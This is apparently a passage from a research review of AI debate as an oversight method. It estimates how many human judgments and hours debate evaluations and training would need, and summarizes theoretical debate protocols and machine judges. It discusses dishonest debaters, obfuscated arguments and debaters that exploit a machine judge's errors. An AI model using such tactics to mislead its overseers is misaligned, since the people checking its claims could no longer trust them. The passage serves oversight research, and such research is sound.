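The answer key may also contain errors. The researchers wrote the statements from published sources and did not have experts verify them. One of the general statements they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, which a careful judge could dispute.

Another experiment could isolate the effect of practice by having half of the new participants first judge a few debates on unrelated topics and see the right answers afterwards. This would add perhaps half an hour per person, several times the length of the debate being tested. Nobody seems to have done this, so it is unclear how much selection, practice and the quotations each contributed to the annotators' accuracy.

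One-time judges are also difficult to screen. An attention check can identify people who did not read the debate, but with one judgment per person there is no way to tell a good judge from a lucky one. Their stated confidence is also less useful than that of practised judges. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85 added only one point and left 28% of the answers. Khan and colleagues' annotators, who had practised giving probabilities, reached 94% at the threshold of 75.

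These studies have an almost unlimited supply of judges. Trained annotators eventually run out of stories they have not seen, while every new participant can judge any question. The sample can also include people with different politics, education and beliefs. This is essential for finding out whether debate persuades only those who were already inclined to agree, a question the small group at New York University could not have answered.

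One-time judges are a very inefficient way to produce reliable labels. If each is right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of about 45 would be needed to match the 88% accuracy that one trained annotator achieved on stories. At ten minutes each, that is seven and a half hours for one label. In practice the errors would not be independent, because people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistakes. If most people start out wrong on a question and only some are persuaded, a vote of 45 could be more likely than a single judge to give the wrong answer.

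## Comparing the studies: how many judgments an evaluation needs

The studies with human judges range from 40 judgments to about 13,200, and the researchers counted judging effort in different ways. The table below compares them. Its judgment counts include consultancies and other comparison conditions as well as debates. "Derived" marks a figure calculated from other published numbers. "Not reported" marks a figure not found in the published accounts, though an appendix or data file may contain it.

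| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judgments | Distinct questions | Minutes per judgment | Total hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues, physics | People | not reported | not reported | not reported | about 60 (rough recollection) | not reported |
| Single-turn study, 2022 | People | 194 | about 13,200 (derived) | 1,472 | about 1 (measured median); 2 (limit) | about 220, judges only (derived) |
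| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | 16 | not reported | not reported | about 1–2 for each of three answers in the pilot (measured medians); 5 for each of two answers in the main task (limit) | not reported |
| Michael and colleagues | People and GPT-4 | 19 | 413 | about 107 in the human debates (derived) | not reported | about 308 for the 154 human debates, all roles (derived) |
| Khan and colleagues, whole project | Models | 30, then 21 | 6,476 | about 200, plus practice | 9–14 (derived) | over 1,000, judges only |
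| Khan and colleagues, final test | Models | 21 | 953 | 47 | 9–14 (derived) | 150–220, judges only (derived) |
| New York University code pilots | Models | 5 | 40 | 8 | not reported | not reported |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 | Models | 68 | 896 | not reported | about 11 (reported mean) | about 164 (derived) |
| Carro and colleagues | Models | 507 | 507 | up to 100 | not reported | not reported |
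| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Models | 192 | 768, half after a debate | not reported | not reported | not reported |

### What the gaps make impossible

The biggest obstacle is missing data on judging times. Only the two crowdwork studies measured how long people took over individual answers, and both gave judges access to the story. Among the studies in which judges depended on the debaters, Rahman and colleagues give an average length, Khan and colleagues give a round total that must be divided by an uncertain number of judgments, and Michael and colleagues report no times. So nobody can say whether the students at New York University reached their verdicts in ten minutes or forty, or how much accuracy an extra ten minutes adds.

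The totals in the last column also measure different things. The 308 hours cover two debaters and a judge, and are based on Julian Michael's recollection. The thousand hours cover only annotators. Dividing each total by its number of judgments would make one project appear to take about ten times as long as the other, although their judges may have spent the same amount of time on each judgment.

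Missing question counts also matter because the number of questions determines how much we can learn about debate on other questions from a given number of judgments. Michael and colleagues publish the average number of sessions per question in each condition, so we can calculate that their human debates covered about 107 questions. The same question could appear in several conditions, so the total for the whole experiment remains unknown.

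### The sample-size formula

Suppose researchers want to know whether judges are right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. They have to choose two error rates. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, usually 80%. If every judgment is independent, each condition then needs about

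*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

judgments, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. An estimated difference counts as significant at the 5% level when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The extra 0.84 moves the expected result far enough past that line for 80% of experiments to cross it. The terms *p*(1 − *p*) are the variances of a single right-or-wrong verdict, which are largest when judges are right half the time.

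For the 84% and 74% that Michael and colleagues found, the variances are 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134 and 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192, and the squared difference is 0.01. An evaluation would therefore need about 256 judgments per condition, or 512 in all.

A five-point difference takes more judgments to detect than a ten-point one. Judges in the final test by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time after debates. Distinguishing that from a hypothetical 83% under some cheaper procedure would take about 775 judgments per condition, roughly three times as many as distinguishing 84% from 74%. Halving the difference would quadruple the number if verdicts varied equally, but they vary less when accuracy is higher. They vary more when accuracy is near 50%, and untrained judges are often right only slightly more than half the time. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385 judgments per condition, about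 50% more than distinguishing 84% from 74%.

Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, well short of 256 each. If the true difference is ten points, an experiment of that size would give a significant result a little less than half the time, and only when the measured difference was about ten points or more. If the true advantage were six points, every significant result would therefore overestimate it. This is a reason to treat the ten points as a rough figure. Khan and colleagues also found a ten-point gap, with nearly four times as many judgments and different debaters, which makes a large overestimate less likely.

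Carro and colleagues did calculate a sample size in advance. To test whether the effect of a procedure depends on the judge's prior belief, they found that 200 people in ten groups would give 80% power. The calculation assumed a "medium" effect, a conventional category in statistical software that means half a standard deviation when comparing two equal groups. For verdicts that are right about half the time, that is 25 percentage points, far more than anyone has found between debate and consultancy. The study ended up with 507 people, but a comparison between the 92 in its main debate condition and the 80 in its consultancy condition has 80% power only for a difference of about 21 points or more.

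### From judgments to hours

The next table converts these numbers into working time at two rates. The first is nine minutes per judgment, the low estimate for paid annotators reading debates between models. The second is two person-hours per session, the figure Michael recalled for debates between people.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgments per condition | Judgments in all | Hours at 9 minutes | Person-hours at 2 hours |
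|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 84% and 74% | 256 | 512 | 77 | 1,024 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 770 | 116 | 1,540 |
| 88% and 83% | 775 | 1,550 | 233 | 3,100 |

An evaluation that can detect a ten-point difference therefore takes about 80 hours with model debaters and about 1,000 with human debaters. At $35 an hour, the evaluation with model debaters costs around $2,700. If each judgment takes 14 minutes, it takes 120 hours and costs $4,200. The 1,000-hour estimate is probably somewhat too high, because a consultancy involves two people, while a debate involves three.

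These hours cover only a final comparison whose design already works. If a team needed as much preparation as Khan and colleagues, who collected almost seven judgments in total for each one in the final test, 77 hours would become more than 500 over the whole project.

Asking people for an answer both before and after the debate can reduce the number of people needed. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, a quarter of the participants changed their answer. At that rate, about 190 people are enough to detect a ten-point gain over their first answers, because those who keep their answer add no noise. This works only when people already have beliefs about the question. A judge who has never heard of a story can only guess before the debate, and subtracting that guess doesn't make the estimate more precise. The design also measures improvement over people's earlier beliefs, so comparing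 debate with consultancy requires a second group.

### Why repeated judgments are worth less

The formula treats verdicts as independent, but verdicts by the same judge are usually correlated, and so are verdicts on the same question, because they share its difficulty.

The approximation for several judgments by one person therefore works for questions too. Researchers divide the number of judgments by the design effect,

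1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is now the number of judgments per question and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same question. It is 0 if the verdicts are unrelated and 1 if all verdicts on a question agree.

Khan and colleagues' final test had 953 judgments on 47 questions, about 20.3 per question. Both values of ρ below are assumptions.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments |
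|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 1 + 19.3 × 0.05 = 1.96 | about 485 |
| 0.20 | 1 + 19.3 × 0.20 = 4.86 | about 196 |

More judges could not make up for this. As the number of judgments per question grows, the equivalent number approaches the number of questions divided by ρ. With 47 questions and ρ at 0.2, it cannot exceed 235.

There is little evidence on the real value of ρ. Michael and colleagues compared how much verdicts varied within a question and across the whole experiment. In human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, and in human consultancies it was 0.21 and 0.20. If the question largely decided the outcome, the variance within questions would be much smaller than the overall variance, so the correlation appears to be near zero. But they had few repeats to compare and could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2.

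Their statistical model also estimates how much judges differ in skill. Converted to the scale used here, its estimates imply that two verdicts by the same person correlate at roughly 0.03 in human debates and 0.1 in human consultancies. Khan and colleagues likewise found that judges' accuracy varied less after debates than after consultancies, mainly because judges differed so much in how they handled dishonest consultants. With few judges, the consultancy result is likely to depend more than the debate result on who the judges are, so a fair comparison may need more people than a study of debate alone.

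The design effect applies most directly to a single percentage, such as the claim that judges are right 88% of the time on questions of this kind. It overstates the uncertainty of comparisons in which both conditions use the same questions, as in the final test. A hard question lowers accuracy in both conditions, so part of its effect cancels out. The rest remains because a question can be easy to judge in a debate but hard to judge in a consultancy. For instance, if one quotation refutes the wrong answer, an opposing debater will produce it, but a dishonest consultant will hide it.

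Spreading the same number of judgments over more questions would have helped. All 21 annotators judged the same 47 questions, but the rule against judging a story twice applies to each person separately, so the experimenters could have given each annotator a different set of 47 from the 200 available questions. Each question would then have received about five judgments, and at a ρ of 0.2 the 953 judgments would have been equivalent to about 540 independent ones instead of 196. The team had used the other questions while refining its debaters, but it might have done better to reserve more questions for testing and collect fewer judgments on each.

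### What a few hundred judgments can settle

With about 250 fairly independent judgments per condition, researchers can find out whether debate beats consultancy by ten points on one kind of question with one set of debaters. A team using AI debaters could repeat the comparison on five different tasks with 400 to 600 hours of judging in total, less than the annotators at Pareto spent on stories alone. Because there is so little evidence from anything other than stories, we would probably learn more from five such experiments than from one experiment five times as large.

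Small differences take many more judgments to detect. To tell 88% accuracy from 85%, researchers would need about 2,000 judgments per condition, or some 600 hours in total at nine minutes each. Showing that two procedures are equally good also takes many judgments. Carro and colleagues inferred that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions because accuracy on them was almost the same, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −15 to +13 points. If the accuracies were identical, researchers would need about 1,700 people per condition to show with 80% power that they lie within five points of each other. To show the same for static and interactive debate, Khan and colleagues would have needed about 720 judgments per condition, three times as many as they had.

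An evaluation of this size is likely to miss rare failures. If a debater has a trick that fools the judge in one debate out of a thousand, there is a 77% chance that it will not occur in 256 debates. Researchers would need about 3,000 debates, or 450 hours of judging, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If judges are wrong 12% of the time anyway, the trick would be hidden among about 360 ordinary mistakes.

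Accuracy figures can't identify such a case, but reading the transcripts might. Michael and colleagues found at least one debate in which the honest debater deliberately lied, believing it would help. But reading can reveal a failure only if it occurs in the sample, and the researchers acknowledge that their debaters may have missed dishonest strategies that would defeat debate. Collecting more judgments of the same debaters would not fix that. People would have to search for those strategies, and a few dozen hours of deliberate attack may be more useful here than several hundred hours of ordinary judging.

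Comparing more procedures takes more judging, both because each procedure needs its own judgments and because each additional comparison is another chance of a false positive. Four procedures make six pairs, so the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by six. Detecting a gap like 84% against 74% then takes almost 400 judgments per procedure instead of 256, or about 240 hours in total. Eight procedures make 28 pairs and would take about 620 hours. Researchers can save some of these hours by comparing each procedure only with a single baseline.

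The correction has affected a published result. Carro and colleagues measured an 11-point gain from the debate among the 127 people who read one before a group discussion, but the *p*-value was 0.118 after they corrected for their other tests.

Many design choices in a debate experiment involve smaller differences than this. Two of Khan and colleagues' design experiments had 152 and 170 judgments, divided between debate and consultancy. With about 80 debates under each of two prompts, a team can reliably detect only differences of around 17 points or more in accuracy. Experiments of that size can show that a prompt works very badly, but not which of two reasonable prompts is better.

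### What future studies should report

Judging time would be the easiest missing figure to supply. The software that shows a transcript can record when the judge opens it and when they submit a verdict. Researchers should publish the median, mean and quartiles for each condition, leaving out time spent waiting for debaters. The recorded times will include some breaks, which is one reason to give the median as well as the mean. The pilot by Parrish and colleagues is a good model, with a median and quartiles for each of three answers. Hours spent debating, training judges and running the experiment belong in separate totals.

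Researchers should also report how many people they recruited and how many they kept, how many judgments each stage took, and how many different questions and transcripts those judgments covered. They should count transcripts separately from questions because verdicts on the same transcript are probably more alike than verdicts on different debates about the same question.

Researchers could let others calculate ρ by releasing every verdict with anonymous codes for the judge, question and transcript. Even a rough estimate from a few studies would help anyone planning the next one. If ρ is 0.05, collecting five judgments per question loses only a sixth of the information, so recruiting more judges is a reasonable way to enlarge an experiment. If ρ is 0.3, more than half is lost, and the effort should go into finding more questions.

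A study that finds no difference should report how large a difference it could have detected. Readers cannot work this out for the two-turn study without the number of judgments.

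## How many human judgments training would need

An evaluation with AI debaters needs about 500 judgments to detect a ten-point difference. The number that training needs depends on whether people judge every debate that earns a reward or only a sample. If they judge every one, training needs one judgment per debate. If they judge a sample, a reward model (a model that predicts people's choices) learns from it to judge the rest, and the number of judgments depends on how many examples the reward model needs and how soon they go out of date.

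### Rewards in a training run

Nobody seems to have trained debaters with a person judging every debate, so the best guide is the size of other reinforcement-learning runs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes three small runs in which language models learned to solve maths problems. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems, 1,024 in total. The researchers kept the versions from steps 320, 460 and 500. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a model learned to use a search tool over 500 steps, making five attempts at each of 256 questions per step. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for turning a pre-trained language model into a finished one, uses 4,096 to 8,192 responses per step.

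When two copies of one model debate each other, one judgment determines the reward for both copies' attempts. The table therefore counts one judgment for every two attempts and assumes each judgment takes nine minutes, the low estimate for Khan and colleagues' annotators.

| Run | Attempts rewarded | Equivalent debates | Judging hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, shortest run | 327,680 | 163,840 | about 24,600 |
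| *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, longest run | 512,000 | 256,000 | 38,400 |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 640,000 | 320,000 | 48,000 |
| *Rufus-Air*, a single step | 4,096–8,192 | 2,048–4,096 | about 310–610 |

The thousand hours that Khan and colleagues' annotators worked would have covered about three of the smaller Rufus-Air steps.

Debate may need fewer judgments than these runs suggest. When a program can check answers against known ones, researchers have little reason to limit how many it checks. In the 460-step maths run, the share of right answers in training rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at 50% to 54% after about 150. By then the model had written about 154,000 answers, equivalent to 77,000 debates. But debating could take longer to learn than maths, because a verdict on three rounds of argument is less reliable than a check on a number. A round figure of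 100,000 judgments is therefore reasonable for a small run but low for a large one.

### Comparisons in a preference dataset

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same request. Some recent datasets are very small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 comparisons on how a model should use what it remembers about a person, and kept 821, from 87 participants. MultiPref, a general-purpose dataset used in *ResponseRank* (2025), has 9,846 comparisons after long texts are removed. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each comparison, which makes about 39,000 judgments.

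Older commercial collections were much larger. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the InternLM2-Reward models of 2024 were trained on 2.4 million preference pairs. The pairs are not public, and their number is weak evidence of how much human labour they took, because developers also use language models to label pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* itself uses human-verified labels to guide the models that do much of its labelling, on the grounds that human annotation is costly, inefficient and sometimes noisy.

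A reward model lets training use each human choice to score many responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with nine billion parameters in batches of 64 requests. The model wrote 16 responses to each request, and the rater compared two of them. The reward model scored all 16, then scored 16 responses to each of another 64 requests on which the rater made no choice. It therefore scored 32 responses for every choice the rater made.

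With this method, fewer than 20,000 choices produced a model as good as one trained in the conventional way on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices would match a billion. At nine minutes each, 20,000 debate verdicts would take 3,000 hours and cost $105,000 in wages at $35 an hour. A well-funded team could afford that but could not be sure of the same result, because the rater in these experiments was another reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, instead of people.

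The simulated rater chose at random according to fixed probabilities, which reproduced some of the noise of human choices but not the effects of people getting tired or changing their minds about what makes a good response. When ten participants in the memory study repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Debate verdicts are probably more consistent, since the questions have right answers and trained judges find them 88% of the time. Still, a debater can learn to cause the remaining errors, and may have more opportunity to do so than a writer of ordinary responses to a simulated rater.

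### Minutes per comparison

Judging a debate takes longer than many preference comparisons, but not always by much. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45 seconds for an ordinary choice between two responses. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from only five annotators and was the baseline for a method the paper promotes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed people as they read pairs of 500-word stories and rated them on six qualities. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took a median of 418.

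CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, measured 419 seconds (about seven minutes) per comparison, excluding unusually long times. Their annotators compared long responses to deliberately difficult questions about a document. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take 11,600 hours, while 100,000 debates at nine minutes each would take 15,000 hours. Much of the time spent on human judging therefore goes to careful reading, which long answers to hard questions require with or without a debate.

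CH-Wang and colleagues also got more from each reading by asking annotators to mark passages they liked or disliked and give reasons, as well as choose the better response. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone. A model then rewrote the disliked passages. In a small test, people preferred the responses of a model trained on these revisions to those of a model trained on the choices alone.

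A debate judge could similarly mark the sentence that decided the case. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment already explained every verdict in writing, so marking a sentence might add little time. Training could then reward the deciding argument instead of everything the winner wrote, and might need fewer verdicts.

### One hundred thousand judgments

Suppose a team wants 100,000 human verdicts on debates about stories. At nine minutes each, the verdicts would take 15,000 hours, which would cost $525,000 at $35 an hour. Adding judges doesn't change that total, but the work finishes sooner and more people have to be recruited and trained. The table assumes that each judge works 20 hours a week and that, as in Khan and colleagues' study, each recruit makes 48 preparatory judgments and 21 of every 30 recruits pass the screening.

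| | 21 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judging hours | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Weeks of judging | about 36 | under 1 |
| Unseen stories needed per judge | about 4,800 | 100 |
| Preparatory judgments | 1,440 | about 69,000 |
| Hours of preparation | about 220 | about 10,300 |

The small group could not produce enough verdicts because it would run out of stories. If each judge answers one question per story, a judge working 20 hours a week would finish all 204 suitable stories in the middle of the second week. By then the group would have produced 4,284 verdicts, about 4% of the total needed.

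A thousand judges would need only 100 stories each, so the existing collection would be enough for this run and one more of the same size. But preparing the judges would take two-thirds as many hours as the judging, raise the wages to about $885,000, and add the two weeks that training and screening took. The team could skip the preparation, but the verdicts might then be more like those of untrained participants.

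Hiring more judges would not provide more questions either. Running 100,000 debates on the 1,929 hard questions about those stories would mean about 52 debates per question. That much repetition is not unusual in reinforcement learning. The 460-step maths run made about 28 attempts at each of roughly 17,000 problems. But every debate on the same question needs a different human judge, and the debaters would spend the whole run on a few hundred science fiction stories, so they might learn to argue about those stories without becoming more honest about anything else.

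A varied training set would need new material that the debaters understand and the judges don't. Michael and colleagues expect this to be hard outside reading comprehension, because judges become more familiar with a subject as they work. Someone who has judged 300 debates about contract law may have become a better judge, but is also less like the uninformed judge whom debate is meant to help. This isn't a problem for annotators comparing ordinary responses, because knowing more about the subject only makes them better at the job.

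A reward model might need only 20,000 verdicts. To collect them, the team would need at least 98 judges, each reading a debate about every one of the 204 stories. Including the time to prepare the judges, this would take about 4,000 hours, four times the work of Khan and colleagues' annotators. That is feasible if the reward model learns as fast from human judges as it did from the simulated rater.

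### Old verdicts and new debaters

The 15,000 hours would be easier to manage if a team could collect all the verdicts in advance, but verdicts go out of date as the debaters change. In the 460-step maths run, for example, the typical answer grew from 521 tokens to 3,917. A word limit would stop debaters from writing more, but not from changing how they quote, attack or evade.

Asghari and colleagues compared several ways of timing the choices. In the conventional method, the rater judges only responses from the starting model, and the reward model then stays fixed. Their best method updates both models after every 64 choices, so the rater always sees recent responses. It also picks pairs the reward model is uncertain about and adds a small correction that keeps training from collapsing, so recent responses account for only part of the tenfold saving. Recent responses still help by themselves,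 and they help more as updates become more frequent.

Frequent updates make human judging hard to schedule. Twenty thousand verdicts in batches of 64 make 313 batches. If 64 people judged at the same time and every batch took nine minutes, the run would take 47 hours. In practice it would take longer, because each batch would last until the slowest judge finished. Asghari and colleagues also tested updates after every 25,600 choices, which would let people work at their own pace. But 25,600 debate verdicts take 3,840 hours of judging, and 100,000 verdicts would be enough for fewer than four such rounds.

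### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

These figures are all based on a judge reading the whole debate. According to the theory of debate, that may be unnecessary, because the debaters can find the one point that has to be checked.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the step by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If her two counts add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number that Alice counts as prime and Bob does not. The judge has checked a short sum in each round and now only has to check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, both counts would have been right in every round, and Bob would have had no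 winning choice.

The judge never counts the primes, but Bob has to know which half of the count is wrong. Irving and colleagues assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know which half is wrong. Real debaters may not be able to tell, which is how obfuscated arguments defeat the method.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that an honest debater has unlimited computing power. It considers a procedure of *T* steps, some of which call for human judgment. One example is a review of research on caffeine and learning, in which someone has to decide whether each study has a clear methodological flaw. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question with yes or no.

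In these protocols, an honest debater does little more work than carrying out the procedure, and the judge does far less. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the procedure, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. This protocol allows cross-examination, in which the participants question separate copies of a debater, and the copies cannot coordinate their answers. Without cross-examination, the debaters repeatedly halve the procedure, as in the prime example.

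In the theorems, the judge's work grows with *S*, the memory the procedure uses, and *l*, the length of a question to the oracle. When people's answers vary, the work also depends on *K*, which measures how far errors in human judgment can change the final result.

| Human answers | Cross-examination | Judge's computation grows as | Human judgments grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | No | *S* log *T* | constant |
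| Always the same | Yes | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Vary at random | Yes | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The two results with cross-examination also hold when Alice has to propose the solution herself and justify it, provided people could check the justification by reading all of it, however long that took.

"Constant" means that the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the procedure, but the number can still be enormous. When people's answers vary, Alice gives the probability that a person would say yes, such as a 75% chance that a rater would call a caffeine study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls people to check her estimate. For *K* = 1, the published protocol requires the poll to detect an error of one six-hundredth, or about 0.17 percentage points. Its formula gives 192 × 150² × log 100 answers, which is about 20 million with natural logarithms. The paper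 does not minimize this number, and its computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. But even an ordinary opinion poll with a margin of error that narrow would need up to 350,000 answers.

*K* can also be large. If a change of one percentage point in people's answers can move the final result by up to ten points, *K* is about 10 and the number of judgments grows a hundredfold. In a procedure where every step matters, *K* can be as large as *T*, and the protocol then needs more human judgments than checking every step would. The protocol saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 100 for a procedure with 10,000 steps.

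The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that people's answers are right apart from random variation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong on some questions. Khan and colleagues' judges were wrong in 12% of debates, and nothing suggests that these errors were purely random.

For training, the paper measures human effort by the number of questions the judge asks people. The debaters predict the answers themselves, which takes no human time. This reduces the human effort per debate but not the number of debates, so a run of 100,000 debates could still send 100,000 disputed steps to people. The number could be somewhat lower because, in the protocol for varying answers, the judge accepts Alice's result if Bob doesn't object.

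### Debate Query Complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect. For a computation of a million steps, about 23 bits are enough. Twenty of them only identify the disputed step, and the other three are the result that Alice claims for that step and the two values it depends on.

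Their main theorem is that a judge can decide a problem by inspecting a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, exactly when the problem belongs to the class PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length, even if solving them would take impossibly long. These are also the problems that debate can decide when the judge has to work quickly, so debate needs very little inspection for any problem it can solve.

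The proof applies the pointing trick to the judge. Suppose the judge would normally read the whole debate and follow some fixed method to reach a verdict. Alice instead writes out every step of that method, including the verdict. Bob points to a step she got wrong, and the judge checks it. If the method has *m* steps, this takes log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must inspect. Each bit's value determines which of two bits the judge inspects next, so after *k* inspections the verdict can depend on at most 2*ᵏ* different bits. If every bit of an *n*-bit input could change the answer, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits, or 20 for a million-bit input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give about 20 as the practical figure, though strictly it is the minimum. If the judge's method took *n*² steps, their construction would still need only 43 inspections.

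This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and it requires the judge to follow a known method that Alice can write out in full. People who decide between two accounts of a story cannot supply such a method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems the cases where the debaters have limited computing power, where nobody can see how the judge works, and where the judge has to consult human values. All three would apply to an AI debate with a human judge.

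### Arguments that survive small errors

Later protocols restrict what Alice may argue, to deal with debaters who cannot find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced one such protocol, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified it and strengthened its guarantees. In the simplified version, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob may choose one of these for further debate or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

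Suppose Alice's claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and she says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misrepresented one. If she had said that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol doesn't allow her to rely on such an argument.

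The process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. If Bob has a one in four chance at each of three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and needs about 190 attempts to be 95% sure of doing so. By comparison, if each claim split into 99 parts at each level, there would be about 970,000 claims at the bottom. Even so, if a person judged the last claim in all 190 attempts, at one minute each, a single question would take more than three hours. A debater that predicts human answers well could presumably do most of the searching alone and submit only the claim it predicts a person will reject.

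Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on the same problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols without Bob, in which a single AI system proves its result to the judge. They too are for computations that consult an oracle.

### What human judges read

The judges in the experiments read far more than the theory requires. Khan and colleagues' annotators read complete transcripts, and Michael and colleagues recommend that judges of future debates base their decisions on the entire transcript. The physics debates by Barnes and colleagues came closest to the theory because the judge based the decision on the last and narrowest round, but without measured times we can't tell whether this saved any effort.

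One part of the theory works in the story debates, because the software verifies quotations for the judge. But disputes often continue after that check. For example, two genuine quotations can suggest different motives for a character. The theory assumes everyone agrees in advance how the answers to small questions determine the answer to the large one. In the prime example, the rule is addition, but there is no such rule for a character's motive, and most of the judge's work is weighing the evidence.

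In theory, debaters also always point to the right place, but in Khan and colleagues' final test, poor quotations from the honest debater contributed to most of the wrong verdicts on debates. When the right answer was hard to show with any quotation, there may have been no right place to point to.

If debaters could reliably reduce a dispute to one claim that takes a minute to check, 100,000 judgments would take 1,700 hours instead of 15,000, and 21 judges could finish in four weeks. Training might also need fewer new stories, because a judge who sees one claim and its quotation learns less of the plot than one who reads a whole debate. But judges may be more likely to misjudge a claim without its context.

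Researchers could test this with existing methods. Some judges would read complete debates, others would read only the last disputed claim and its quotations, and the software would time both groups. With 775 judgments in each group, enough to distinguish 88% accuracy from 83%, the test would take about 130 hours of judging if each judgment of the short version took a minute.

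## Training debaters on the verdicts of a machine judge

A machine judge trained on human verdicts could save most of the 15,000 hours that people would need to judge every debate in a small training run. Several teams have trained debaters on the verdicts of machine judges, and most of these teams used no human judgments. The main risk is judge hacking, in which the debaters learn to exploit the machine judge's errors.

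### The plan for a machine judge

Michael and colleagues would start with hard questions on many subjects, each with a known right answer and a plausible wrong one. Skilled judges who are not experts in those subjects would decide debates between AI systems, human experts or both. The judges would practise estimating probabilities and get continuous feedback. A model would then learn from their verdicts how to judge debates. The debaters would train by self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other and the machine judge's verdict determines the reward. People would keep judging some debates as the debaters improved or moved to new subjects, and the machine judge would learn from these verdicts too.

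The machine judge could learn to predict the right answer, the probability a human judge would give, or a mixture of the two. The choice matters when human judges are wrong. If a misleading quotation fools most of them, a model that predicts their verdicts learns to make the same mistake. A model that predicts right answers can learn to avoid it, but only from questions whose answers are already known.

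One obstacle Michael and colleagues list is that the machine judge's verdicts may not depend on the debate. The QuALITY stories are in the public domain, so a language model may have memorized their endings in training. It would then give the same verdict, and the same reward, however well the honest debater argued, and the debaters would learn nothing. Training the judge on human verdicts might help, because the human judges did not know the stories, but Michael and colleagues are unsure whether this would be enough.

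Collecting enough human judgments is another obstacle, because the judges must not already know the answers. Human verdicts may also become unreliable on very hard questions, or on questions where people hold strong false beliefs. Some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a pattern learned from thousands of examples, may be impossible to defend with a few quotations. Finally, debaters have to discover effective dishonest strategies during training so that honest debaters can learn to answer them. A model already trained to be honest may never try these strategies, and a more capable model might later find one that honest debaters haven't learned to refute.

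### Fine-tuning a judge on 569 samples

Khan and colleagues tested whether human debate data could improve a machine judge. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples. The model judged better when it was trained to give the correct answers, but not when it was trained to imitate people's written reasoning.

If each sample came from one human judgment, the data took about 85 to 130 hours of judging. But the version that worked depended on an answer key, which would not exist for the questions debate is meant to settle. The model may also have learned to rely on what it already knew about the stories, the problem Michael and colleagues warned about.

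GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure to learn from human reasoning is only weak evidence against the plan, because it was a weak model and 569 samples are few compared with the 20,000 choices a reward model might need. A judge's written explanation may also leave out much of what led to the verdict. A model could learn to write similar explanations without learning which quotations to trust.

### Self-play with a judge trained on human verdicts

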